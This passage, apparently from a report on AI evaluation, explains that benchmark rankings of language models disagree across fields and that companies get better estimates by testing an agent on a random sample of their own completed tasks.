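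The six newer systems compared in *LLMs as Adaptive Meta-Solvers* ranked in nearly opposite orders on NL4Opt and MIPLIB-NL. Gemini 3.1 Pro came last on NL4Opt and first on MIPLIB-NL. The rank correlation was −0.81, where 1 would mean the same order and −1 the exact reverse. Six systems are too few to show that a high NL4Opt score predicts a low MIPLIB-NL score, and their NL4Opt scores were within about six points of each other. But a company that chose the system with the highest NL4Opt score would have picked one that scored 11 points below the best on MIPLIB-NL.

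Combining many benchmarks reduces the noise but does not remove the problem. Epoch's Capabilities Index puts GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 roughly level, although they differed by 17 points on Epoch's own work. The average can also hide differences between fields. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives GPT-6 Astra 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 164 on the overall index, but on software engineering alone GPT-6 Astra gets 164 and Claude Fable 5.1 gets 167. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern on 206 professional tasks from fields such as chip design, law and finance. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first overall but did poorly in software engineering.

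For choosing a product, then, a benchmark from the right field is worth more than a higher average across many fields.

### Testing a sample of one's own tasks

A company can avoid most of these problems by giving the agent a random sample of large tasks that its staff have already completed. Experts can then compare the agent's work with the existing results. If the agent gets 12 out of 30 tasks right, its estimated success rate is 40%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 25% to 58%. This is far less precise than a HumanEval score, which has a margin of 3.3 points, but it measures performance on the work that the company wants done.

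The sample has to be random. If staff pick tasks with tidy data and clear instructions because those are easier to set up, the coverage problem returns. Each task also needs the files, tools and time that the agent would have in actual use. Graders should record silent failures separately from crashes.

Such an estimate soon goes out of date. OpenAI's success rate on two- to four-hour tasks doubled between March and October 2026, so a company that ran its test in the spring would have needed to rerun it by the autumn.
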